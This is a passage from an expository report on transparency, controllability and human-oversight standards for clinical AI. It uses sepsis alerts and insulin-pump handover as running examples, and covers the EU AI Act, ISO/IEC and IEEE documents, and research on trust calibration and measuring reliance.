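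| Group | Score | Evidence | Missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | Manual; interactive tutorial | A reason for each alert |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | Label identifying the flag as software output | Public information on the data collected |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | System description; validation report | A high-level model or simulation that certifiers can examine |
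| Investigators | 2 | Replay of patient data; log of readings, alerts and button presses | A log in a recognised format |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | ISO 9001 certificate; ethical risk assessment | A process of ethical governance |

The scores for users and investigators are based on the levels set out above, with blood results in place of a robot's sensors and alerts in place of its movements. The other three scores are more provisional because they are based on the levels that Winfield and colleagues mention in their two examples.

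Some of the scores are debatable. The tutorial looks a little like the "what if?" function of level 4, but it uses invented cases. At level 4, the software would have to answer a nurse's hypothetical question about a real patient, such as what the score would be if the patient's blood pressure recovered. The investigators' score is harsh, because the log already includes the software's main decision, whether to issue an alert, and misses level 3 only because its format is private.

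The bystanders' score is probably too high. Staff can see from the label that the flag came from software, but a patient who never sees the screen may not learn that the hospital uses the system.

### The gap that matters most to the nurse

For the bedside nurse, the most important gap is at level 3, where the system does not give a reason for each alert. Adam Hart can see the dialysis catheter, but a flag that reads "78" gives him no readings to consider alongside it. If the flag listed low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and a high lactate, he could at least judge whether those readings might have another cause.

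The published standard is consistent with this. According to Winikoff and colleagues, its example of a medical diagnosis system calls for levels 1 to 4 for clinicians, which include interactive information on how the system works and answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. The invented alert meets only half of these requirements.

People asked about clinical AI also consider reasons much more important than general descriptions. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), 68% of participants rated an explanation of the determining factors as essential, and 68% said the same of the model's confidence level. Only 24% considered information on how the model works in general essential, which is what levels 1 and 2 provide. The highest share, 84%, was for human review of the decision, which concerns control more than information. These preferences do not show that a nurse with reasons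 on the screen would make better decisions.

Even a "why?" function might not have helped Hart much, because it would list what raised the score, and he needed to know what information the model did not use. A "what if?" function could show this indirectly. A nurse who entered kidney failure and saw no change in the score would learn that the model did not use it, but few nurses in an emergency department would have time to check.

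A simpler remedy would be to add the line "does not take account of dialysis" to the flag. This would not raise the alert's score, because the line neither gives a reason for the alert nor answers a hypothetical question, and the manual may already contain the same fact. Scores on the scale depend much more on which kinds of information a system can provide than on whether a particular fact reaches the nurse in time, even though IEEE's definition of transparency requires information to be relevant and usable.

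Winikoff and colleagues built a more detailed scoresheet for explanations because they found IEEE's coverage of them thin. They say IEEE's medical example leaves out whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning, how confident the system is, how far the explanation applies to other cases, and whether a user can ask why the system chose one answer over another. For a dialysis patient with low blood pressure, "why sepsis rather than a heart problem?" may be a better question than "why sepsis?"

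The scoresheet has no levels and no pass mark. When its three creators applied it to a system that generates medical scans, they found information on how the system worked and how well it performed, but nothing about an individual image except a confidence figure such as 0.85. Only they had used the scoresheet when they published it, so it is not yet clear whether other assessors would fill it in the same way.

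A specification for the next version of the sepsis alert could combine the two documents. It might require levels 1 to 4 for users, a confidence figure, and a notice on the flag whenever a patient has a condition the model does not cover. It might also require level 4 for investigators, so that the log preserves the reasons the nurse saw.

### Disclosure lists, legal instructions and the European draft

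IEEE 7001 covers how much transparency a product offers. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) sorts the information that can be disclosed into a common scheme, describes what each item means and relates the items to the aims of different stakeholders. A formal vote on adopting the final text in Europe ended in August 2025.

The contents page of an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), lists four layers. The context layer covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices. The system layer covers intended purposes, limitations, uses the maker rules out, logging and human factors. Below these are layers for the model and the datasets behind it.

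For a sepsis alert, the maker would put "not for patients on dialysis" under precluded uses and the shortage of such patients in the training data under data biases and limitations. The list guards well against omissions, but it has no equivalent of IEEE's levels, and human factors is one short heading among the technical characteristics, so a maker could fill in every item and still give the nurse only a score.

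Article 13 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as VDE quotes it. A deployer is the person or organisation using the system under its own authority, usually the hospital in the case of a sepsis alert.

The main document that Article 13 requires is a set of instructions for use. They must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and they must suit the people who will use them. VDE's list of contents includes:

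- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations
- any changes the provider has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight
- the hardware and maintenance the system needs
- how the system keeps its logs

Good instructions of this kind would count as level 1 on IEEE's scale for users. VDE's list does not require a reason beside each alert, though a provider might need to give one to make the output interpretable. The instructions may also go to the hospital's IT department and never reach the ward.

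Other articles of the Act correspond to other IEEE groups. Article 50, which is similar to level 1 for the public, requires makers of certain systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It would apply to a telephone agent like Sofiya in a European hospital. For investigators, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points to Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must be good enough to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. The invented alert's log might be good enough, but only if the company also keeps old versions of the model. If the company discards the old version after retraining, an investigator can see its inputs and outputs but cannot rerun the calculation.

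The second part of the European AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229-2, is meant to set out these duties in more detail. According to CEN-CENELEC's abstract, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. VDE adds that it should help these organisations handle transparency throughout a system's life. It was still a draft in November 2026, and neither description lists the documents or functions a maker would have to produce.

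| Document | Standing | What the designer produces |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary standard | Functions, documents and logs for a chosen level, with evidence for each group |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Voluntary taxonomy | Disclosures about the context, system, model and datasets |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law for high-risk systems | A system whose output deployers can interpret, with instructions for use |
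| prEN 18229-2 | Draft | Not settled; the draft contains requirements and guidance |

The European standard may not adopt IEEE's higher levels. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed the October 2021 draft of IEEE 7001 for the European Commission's research service. They found the draft useful for human oversight and record-keeping, especially its guidance on logging decisions and internal events. But they judged that some of the highest levels might be hard to achieve or depend on experimental methods, and that the Act, then still a proposal, did not strictly require them. They preferred basic methods that were mature and robust. That preference is sensible for a legal standard, which has to be achievable, but it could leave the nurse's most important gap unfilled.

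### Difficulties the drafters admit

Winfield and colleagues report that the working group could not always foresee what a stakeholder would want the information for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to test it. They therefore describe IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard, and hoped that others would write branches of it for particular fields, including healthcare. Until then, a risk assessment has to establish the purpose for each product. The sepsis example suggests that this can work. If the purpose is to help a nurse decide about fluids within minutes, a reason and a warning about dialysis fairly clearly matter more than a better manual. However, the maker does the risk assessment, and could choose the wrong purpose if it never asked the nurses.

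The group also debated whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should interpret it for the reader. An interpretation is easier to use but can introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues noted that some of the higher levels needed techniques that were not ready in 2021, such as those for answering "why?" and "what if?" questions from non-experts. They argued that an assessment is still worthwhile when it exposes a gap, because a buyer can learn from an honest low score.

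Since then, producing an answer has become easier than checking whether it is true. When Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plan a trip to Wellington and then questioned its choices, it handled "why?" and "why not?" better than they had expected, but they found no information on whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. A false explanation would breach IEEE's honesty requirement, but someone would first have to detect that it was false.

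They suggest a test that would suit a sepsis alert. A tester picks two patients whom the software assesses differently and asks it to explain the alert for the first. If the explanation cites only blood pressure and heart rate, and these are the same in both patients, it has left out whatever made the difference.

The drafters' third worry is that transparency can make people too confident. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model led people to trust it too much, and they note that this may add to automation bias. They offer no specific remedy. RoboTED's manual warns parents about over-trusting the toy, but a warning in a manual is unlikely to help a nurse much during a shift. The levels don't account for over-trust either, since an alert could reach level 4 with explanations so persuasive that nurses stopped checking the patient. Only experiments on how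 clinicians use explanations can show whether the explanations help them.

Transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. RoboTED's explanations might reveal something personal about the child who owns it, and engineers often rely on secrecy as a first line of defence against attackers. The proposed answer is again to set transparency levels through a risk assessment, together with established security standards such as ISO 27001. In the draft's example of a medical decision support system, an assessor checks that the software encrypts patient information in storage and in transit, and that only listed providers can see it.

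nextVac avoids much of the conflict by keeping personal data out of its log. A sepsis alert can't do that, because an investigator needs the patient's readings to work out what happened, so the hospital has to restrict who can open the log instead. The screen needs similar care. If a flag on a monitor in a corridor gave a patient's HIV treatment as a reason for the alert, visitors could read it too. The designer could show only the score there and keep the reasons in the patient's chart, though the nurse would then need a few more seconds to find them.

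## Requirements for operator control and handover

A nurse who understands why an insulin pump is about to give too much insulin still needs a way to stop it and enough time to do so. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers the technical side of control, mostly what a system must be able to do before anyone can control it. It comes from the subcommittee on AI rather than the ergonomics committee.

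The subcommittee describes the specification as mainly guidance for design and use, although one clause contains requirements. The definitions and the account of system states are free to read. Only the titles of the clauses on handover, cost and testing are public, so this section relies on the definitions and the introduction to indicate what those clauses cover.

### States that a nurse can see and change

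Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how it works. ISO/IEC require that the system can show its state to the controller, and that it accepts and carries out instructions that change that state. A pump would not be controllable if it never showed its dose or if its pause button were broken.

The controller can be an authorised person or "another external agent", which includes other software. An AI system never controls itself under this definition. A safety cut-off inside an insulin pump therefore counts as an external controller of the dosing algorithm, even if the same company built both.

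A state is a stage of operation, such as dosing automatically, paused, or waiting for a new syringe. The subcommittee recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and have a defined way to enter it. "Paused" meets these criteria, but "unsure about the dose" meets them only once the designer decides what level of uncertainty triggers it and what the pump then does.

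Being safe is different from working properly. In the subcommittee's example, credit software that wrongly blocks a loan has failed without becoming unsafe. The opposite case is more worrying in a hospital. A pump that correctly applies its dosing formula to a faulty glucose reading endangers the patient, even though it is operating as specified and shows no sign of a fault.

Uncertain states count as unsafe. If nobody can tell whether the glucose sensor is working, the designer should assume that it isn't. A system is also unsafe when it is "out of control", meaning that it can't receive or carry out instructions, perhaps because it has lost its connection or has a defect.

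Deep learning makes it harder to list the states because designers cannot work out every possible output in advance. The subcommittee therefore accepts that unidentified states can always exist. A pump designer could reduce the problem by setting simple limits outside the model, such as a maximum dose per hour, that the pump could not exceed even if the model produced a strange output.

A system can change state because a controller instructs it to, a built-in condition is met, or an outside event forces the change. It may then need time to adapt to how its surroundings react. For example, an insulin pump can change its rate in a second, but the patient's glucose takes much longer to respond. If the change fails, the system may have to return to its earlier state and try again, which takes more time.

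### Control points and the transfer of control

Control points can be physical switches, software functions, or components that receive signals. A pump might have a pause button, a rate setting, a glucose target and a link for commands from the hospital's record system. The *span of control* is the subset of control points that a controller uses for a particular purpose. To deal with falling glucose, a nurse needs the pause button and the rate setting. The hospital might let only physicians change the target.

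*Engagement* is the process of taking over a set of control points, and *disengagement* is the process of releasing them. A transfer of control needs both, but the new controller does not have to change anything. For example, a nurse who has taken over the rate setting is in control even if they leave the rate unchanged.

The order of these steps matters because if the pump's software releases the rate setting before the nurse takes it over, nobody is controlling the dose. If the software never releases the setting, the algorithm may raise the rate again after the nurse lowers it. The subcommittee notes that engagement can include a confirmation. A designer could use that confirmation to keep the software in control until the nurse presses "take over", and then lock the software out until the nurse hands control back. There is also a clause on collaborative control, but it is not clear from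 the title how two controllers should share a system.

Effective control has to work as intended, through the right control points, and with acceptable side effects. The subcommittee allows controllers to use ordinary functions not designed for control. For example, a nurse whose pump had no pause button could set the rate to zero. That might be adequate when there is no urgency, but in an emergency a dedicated button is quicker and harder to get wrong.

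### Cost, uncertainty and testing

ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources a controller spends, including time, space, energy and materials, and the effects on the surroundings. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits and interrupts the system and the controller as little as possible. In intensive care, the interruption can be the largest cost because the nurse who attends to the pump may have to leave another patient. One clause covers how to estimate the cost of a transfer, but its title doesn't specify a method or limit.

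During a transfer of control, the pump may have no signal that anyone has heard its alarm, and the nurse may not know whether the pump has stopped dosing. Designers can reduce both problems with a simple "I'm coming" button and a display that reads "Paused: nurse in control".

The last clause covers verification and validation. In engineering, verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. The subcommittee divides verification into functional and non-functional testing. For the pump, a functional test would check whether the pause button pauses the dose, and a non-functional test might measure how quickly the dose pauses when the hospital network is busy. Validation would have to include nurses, because a pump can pass both tests and still be too confusing for them to take over.

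The clause also includes "retrospective validation", which, judging by the title, takes place after the system has been in use. A hospital could contribute its records of real handovers, including how long each took and whether the nurse understood the problem. The annexes contain example documentation for verification and validation, so a buyer can reasonably ask a vendor for both reports.

### What Article 14 requires

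Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reprints the article and explains it paragraph by paragraph.

The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second defines the purpose of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

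Under the third paragraph, oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider could build an automatic pause into an insulin pump, or identify a rule for the hospital to follow, such as always having a trained nurse on the unit.

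The fourth paragraph lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

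A fifth paragraph, on remote biometric identification, normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article gives no time limit and no test of what "effectively" means. A provider could fit a good stop button to a pump that usually has to be stopped sooner than any nurse could reach it. A regulator could object under the requirement for effective oversight, but would have no figure to apply.

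AESIA also uses a smart insulin pump as an example. A physical fault corrupts a blood reading, the software proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it. The agency argues that someone should have supervised the prescription. This is sound advice for a pump that proposes doses, but a closed-loop pump changes the dose too often for a doctor to approve each change. Elsewhere the agency accepts that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and adds that a system needs more checking and governance when people can exercise less oversight. Much of the safety work for a closed-loop pump therefore has to happen before it enters clinical use.

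### The draft European standard on human oversight

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to turn Article 14 into requirements makers can follow. In December 2025, AESIA still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. In the 2026 version, oversight has its own document of about 29 pages. The interpretations below are based on the ordinary meaning of the clause titles on DIN's contents page.

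The draft's opening clauses cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting oversight measures. Other clauses cover cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time, and cases of "overload and conflict". Starting with risk is sensible because a maker who has worked out how much time a person would have to react is less likely to rely on someone who would be too late.

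The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories. The table applies them to an insulin pump in intensive care.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A physician and a pharmacist go through the night's doses the next morning | Too late to prevent harm during the night |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A nurse comes when the pump predicts that glucose will leave the safe range | Fails if the alarm does not sound or the nurse takes too long |
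| Continuous monitoring | Someone watches the glucose and the dose throughout | Takes up a person's whole attention, which is hard to sustain |

A hospital would probably want more than one of these measures. The morning review is too late to help a patient whose glucose fell at 3 a.m., but it may be the only one that shows the pump has given slightly too much insulin every night for a week.

The draft's functions for intervening match the wording of Article 14. *Disregarding* an output means taking no action on it, as Adam Hart did when he refused to give the fluids that the sepsis alert had prompted. *Overriding* it means substituting a different decision, such as setting the pump to two units an hour when the algorithm has chosen four. *Reversing* it means undoing what the system has done. The last function is a *safe state transition*, such as pausing the pump.

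Reversal is the most difficult of these in medicine. A nurse can cancel an insulin order before anyone acts on it, but once the insulin is in a patient's blood, the nurse can only counteract it with glucose. ISO/IEC warn that some side effects are irreversible, but name materials processing and manufacturing as the fields that need particular care. A pump maker would have to decide what "reverse" means, and might have to state in the instructions that the function covers only future doses.

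Another group of clauses covers measures that a provider leaves to the deployer. One is titled "Limitations on residual risk", where residual risk is the risk that remains after other precautions. It may limit how much danger a provider can leave for hospital staff to manage. Such a limit would be valuable because a weak design can look adequate on paper if the manual makes an attentive nurse responsible for every remaining hazard.

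### Where the votes stand

ISO/IEC TS 8200 was published in April 2024, but the newer documents on oversight are unfinished. The German consultation on prEN 18229-3 closed in October 2026. Two weeks later, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reported that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published. The rest, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

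European standards normally go through two votes, one at the end of the public enquiry and a formal vote on the revised text. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that allows a standard to be published directly after a positive enquiry vote. Comments from the enquiry are then held over until the next version. If prEN 18229-3 skips the formal vote, manufacturers will have a standard sooner, but any faults that hospitals or engineers pointed out in the handover clauses could remain in the first edition.

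The international counterpart is the draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring, for any kind of organisation and throughout a system's life. Its title suggests advice more than requirements, though ISO and IEC plan to publish it as an International Standard.

Voting on that draft opened on 24 November 2025 and was due to last twelve weeks. According to ISO (2026), a draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and then must pass a confirming vote on the final text. The Serbian and German catalogues list the draft but do not give a voting result.

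### Handing over an infusion pump

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* sets out the practical questions that these documents leave to the designer. Its example is an autonomous insulin pump in intensive care. The designer has to decide when the pump should hand over control, what it should hand over, to whom, and how.

In the York example, a patient's glucose does not respond enough to insulin, and the pump predicts that it will be unable to bring the glucose under control. The pump has to predict this because waiting until glucose has left the safe range leaves the nurse no time to respond. But predictions made further ahead are wrong more often, so a designer who wants early warnings has to accept some false alarms. Nurses who hear too many false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones.

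The nurse whom the pump alerts must be an authorised controller in ISO/IEC's sense. A temporary nurse without permission to change the insulin rate could answer the alarm but could not complete the transfer of control. The patient's own nurse may be on a break or busy with a cardiac arrest. The designer should therefore provide a second recipient, such as the nurse in charge, and decide how long the pump waits before alerting that person.

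The nurse also needs enough information to use the control points. The York pump provides the reason for the alert, the history of its insulin doses, and its projection of what will happen next. The history may be the most useful, because a nurse who sees that the pump has doubled the dose in an hour without effect might check for a disconnected tube before giving more insulin.

The pump sounds an alarm for a nurse who is nearby and places an alert in the patient's electronic record for one who is at a computer. York's example ends with the nurse reviewing and acting on the information. A full design would also need the confirmation described above, so that everyone at the bedside can tell who is in control.

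Some situations need a clinician's attention but not a handover. In another of the University of York's examples, the pump uses one of several dosing scales and calculates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different scale. It switches scale and displays an "uncertainty marker". If the 70% figure is accurate, about three in ten of these switches will be mistakes. The pump would be safer if it switched by itself only when the new scale gives less insulin, and waited for a nurse when it gives more. That rule would need an exception for patients whose glucose is already dangerously high.

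York's guidance also covers a case in which the nurse needs control because the normal procedure is too slow. The nurse notices that a patient who will need insulin has no prescription. A doctor gives a verbal order and intends to write it up later. The pump normally requires an electronic order, but it has a manual override and reminds the doctor to complete the record. Without the override, the nurse might have to leave the patient untreated or look for another pump.

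### A ten-minute limit

A hypothetical example shows why the draft standard's clause on reaction time matters. Suppose a patient's glucose is falling and will cross the safe limit in 10 minutes. The nurse takes 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 4 to reach the bed and 4 to work out what is wrong. The handover takes 11 minutes, which is one minute too long, and the nurse still has to change the dose.

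Small changes in the situation have a large effect.

| Situation | Notice | Arrive | Diagnose | Total | Time left out of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | −1 |
| Pump displays the likely cause | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Nurse already at the bedside | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nurse busy with another emergency | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | −6 |

A better screen saves two minutes. That is just enough in the original case, but it makes little difference when the nurse is busy elsewhere. A maker who tested the pump only with nurses standing beside it would conclude that handover works well. The maker should therefore plan for nights when nurses are busier than average.

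Even the positive figures are too optimistic, because insulin keeps working after the pump stops. If the pump has to stop at least 6 minutes before the predicted crossing to have a good chance of preventing it, someone has to pause it within 4 minutes of the alarm. The nurse at the bedside needs 5 minutes, which is also too late. The pump must therefore be able to pause by itself.

A pause is an imperfect safe state, however, because the patient's glucose may keep falling from the insulin already given, and a pump that holds only insulin can't correct that. Too little insulin becomes a danger later. The pause mainly gives the nurse time to respond. When the nurse arrives after 7 minutes, the dose has already stopped. The nurse then measures the patient's glucose and decides whether to give sugar and when to restart the pump.

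Article 14 describes a stop that a person can use, such as the stop button. The automatic pause is instead what ISO/IEC call an automated transition, which occurs when the system meets a defined condition. The draft standard's clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible seems to connect the two. A maker could use the figures above to document why the pump cannot depend on a nurse, and then test the pause much more strictly than the alarm.

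### The ironies of automation

The main objection to these requirements is older than the standards. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation made operators of industrial plants worse at the tasks it left them. Designers automated whatever they could, and operators had to watch the process and step in when something went badly wrong.

Skills fade without use, so an operator who rarely controls the process by hand will be clumsy when they have to take over. Diagnosis also depends on knowing what the process has been doing recently, and someone who has not been controlling it needs time to find out. People are poor at watching for rare events. Earlier research on vigilance found that attention to a display where little happens declines within about half an hour.

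Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. An insulin pump could easily hide the effect of an infection this way. As the infection pushes the patient's glucose up, the pump gives more and more insulin, and the glucose reading stays flat until the pump reaches its maximum dose. A nurse who sees only that reading gets no warning until then. A display of the dose over time would reveal the problem much earlier.

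The objection applies only partly to the pump, because an intensive-care nurse does not sit in front of it all night. The nurse washes and turns the patient, gives other drugs and talks to the family, and may notice sweating or confusion before any alarm sounds. The University of York makes a related point, that automation changes what people do more than it replaces them. A nurse busy with other work is more likely to be away from the pump when it needs attention than to be bored.

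Nurses who managed insulin by hand for years before automated insulin pumps arrived can draw on that experience when they have to take over, but those who train after every bed has a pump may never acquire it. Bainbridge predicted this problem in industry, where the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned on manual ones. A hospital might therefore have few problems in the first years and more later, when the experienced staff retire. Studies of AI in use can test whether clinicians do lose skills in this way.

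The public parts of the standards and the law answer some of the objection much better than others.

| Part of the objection | Provisions that bear on it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The person cannot react in time | Draft clauses on reaction time, infeasible intervention and safe state; ISO/IEC clauses on the cost of transfer | Little, if the maker uses realistic times |
| The person lacks a current picture | Article 14 on monitoring and interpretation; draft clause on interpreting outputs | Time to absorb the information |
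| Attention declines | Article 14 on awareness of automation bias; draft clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias | Limits on how long someone can usefully watch |
| Skill fades | Draft clause on training material | Regular practice at taking over |

The standards deal best with the problem of time, which a designer can measure and allow for by building in a pause, and worst with the loss of skill. No clause title in the draft mentions practice or refresher training, although the full text might. ISO/IEC's definition of cost also helps little, because it counts what people spend when they exercise control, and skill fades when they don't exercise it. A maker could estimate the cost of every handover correctly and still miss that operators are gradually losing the ability to perform one.

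AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately makes mistakes to test whether its users notice. This would be dangerous on a live insulin pump, but a training simulator could do it safely. AESIA also recommends that training for high-risk systems include an assessment of what people have learned. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing series from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats human operators' ability to do the task as an assumption that may be false. It also calls for healthy working conditions and enough time for review.

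It may be hard to turn such advice into a standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist could specify the skills an overseer needs or the longest time anyone should spend on oversight, but more items could always be added. A hospital could meet every item and still have a nurse who freezes when the pump hands over control. An empirical test would reveal this, but someone would have to decide how often to repeat it.

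For the pump, a useful test would be an unannounced night drill on a simulator, with the nurse already responsible for another patient. The hospital would record how long the nurse took to notice the problem, arrive and diagnose it, and whether the nurse chose a safe dose. Repeating the drill every few months would also give the nurse practice, much as Bainbridge suggested for industrial operators. The drills would take nurses away from patients, so hospitals would probably be reluctant to run them unless a rule or contract required it.

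The automatic pause makes this practice more important. If the pump handles simple failures itself, nurses will take over less often, and only in cases that a pause could not solve.

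## Trust: what the standards ask for and how reliance is measured

Regular practice at taking over will not help a nurse who trusts the insulin pump too much to step in, and no standard can require that nurse to trust it less. Standards bind manufacturers, and can bind hospitals through contracts and laws, but people form trust from experience, training and what their colleagues tell them. A hospital can order its staff to follow an alert, but they may then rely on it without trusting it, as Melissa Beebe did.

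A standard can instead call for the maker to provide evidence that the system is trustworthy and to design it so that people's reliance stays in line with its performance. This design goal is close to "appropriate trust" in ISO/TR 9241-810.

### Evidence that a system deserves trust

*Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (Saad, Dias and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties of trustworthy clinical AI, based partly on the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. They are robustness, generalisation, explainability, accountability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness and privacy. A maker can produce evidence for each, for example by testing how well a sepsis model generalises to a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

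To turn the properties into tasks, they applied a checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020 to a project on Parkinson's disease. Ten of the project's developers rated the importance of each part. Accuracy and privacy were in the top group, with scores between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10. Human oversight was in the next group, between 6.0 and 6.8, and the effect on people's work and skills scored 4.8. Ten people on one project cannot represent developers in general, but a team with these priorities could easily collect good evidence about its model and very little about the people who use it.

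Some philosophers object to calling software trustworthy because they think only people can be. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, consider the criticism justified but keep the term because it is well established. They also describe a narrower view, that people should give AI at most the kind of trust they give a source of information. This view suits a sepsis alert well, because clinicians need to judge how often the alert is right and for which patients, not whether it is benevolent.

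### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Lee and See (2004) describe how trust leads to reliance in *Trust in automation*. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. A nurse may trust a pump's automatic mode and still dose by hand because setting up that mode takes too long.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust can lead to *misuse*, which is relying on automation when one should not. For example, after the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust can lead to *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

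Parasuraman and Riley, who set out the two terms in 1997, noted that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alert catches 90% of them but also goes off for 10% of the others. It produces 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is right. Nurses who learn to doubt this alert are fairly well calibrated, and a campaign to raise their trust would make their calibration worse. The maker could change the threshold, but the alert would then probably miss more cases.

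Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular groups of patients. Suppose another alert is right for 72 of 80 ordinary patients and 8 of 20 dialysis patients. It is right 80% of the time overall, but a nurse who gives every alert 80% trust will trust it too little for ordinary patients and far too much for dialysis patients. Lee and See use *specificity* for how closely trust follows a particular function or situation, and *resolution* for how finely it distinguishes levels of capability. Adam Hart's refusal to give the fluids is an example of a judgement about one situation that implies nothing about the alert in general.

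Their first design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A designer should show the system's past performance and how it varied with the situation, show intermediate results, and explain what the system is for. For the alert above, that means showing the dialysis figure separately.

Some features raise trust without making the system better. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice, if people can tell when to rely on it. This is difficult for makers, who usually compete on model accuracy alone.

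### What questionnaires measure

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five negative ratings and average all 12.

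The evidence behind the questionnaire is weak. According to HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review, the questionnaire's creators tested single words but published full sentences, and did not report how they turned the words into sentences.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one performing well and the other failing. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though one measure of fit still missed its target. The researchers recommend reporting both scores. An average could hide the difference between a nurse with no strong feelings about an alert and one who trusts it for most patients but is very wary of it for a few.

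*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is more favourable. In its first study, 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were much higher for the good versions and predicted whether people intended to use the system. The researchers also validated a short form with three statements: the user is confident in the assistant, the assistant is reliable, and the user can trust it. A nurse could answer these during a shift, but all three are positive, so the form has no separate score for distrust.

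Different trust questionnaires may not measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Sato, Braitman and colleagues (2024) found this when they compared Jian and colleagues' scale with another common one. A hospital therefore should not compare two vendors' trust scores unless both used the same questionnaire.

The larger gap is between what people say and what they do. The participants who read about the medical app never used it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation. People with a general tendency to trust may even monitor automation better. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale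 of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

### What behaviour shows

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the system's recommendation. It overestimates reliance because it includes cases in which the clinician would have made the same decision without the system.

Researchers can avoid this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this first answer. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the advice. The *weight of advice* is how far they move towards it. If a physician plans to give 10 units of insulin, the software recommends 20 and the physician settles on 15, the weight is 0.5. The method suits an X-ray, which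 a radiologist can read first without help, but is less natural for a sepsis alert, which may go off before the nurse has thought of sepsis.

Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. To do that, researchers have to count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them used novices, so the error rates in those studies may not apply to experienced nurses.

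### Two clinicians

Suppose two clinicians each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases with advice that is right in 80 of them. Because there are only two answers, a clinician who rejects wrong advice is correct.

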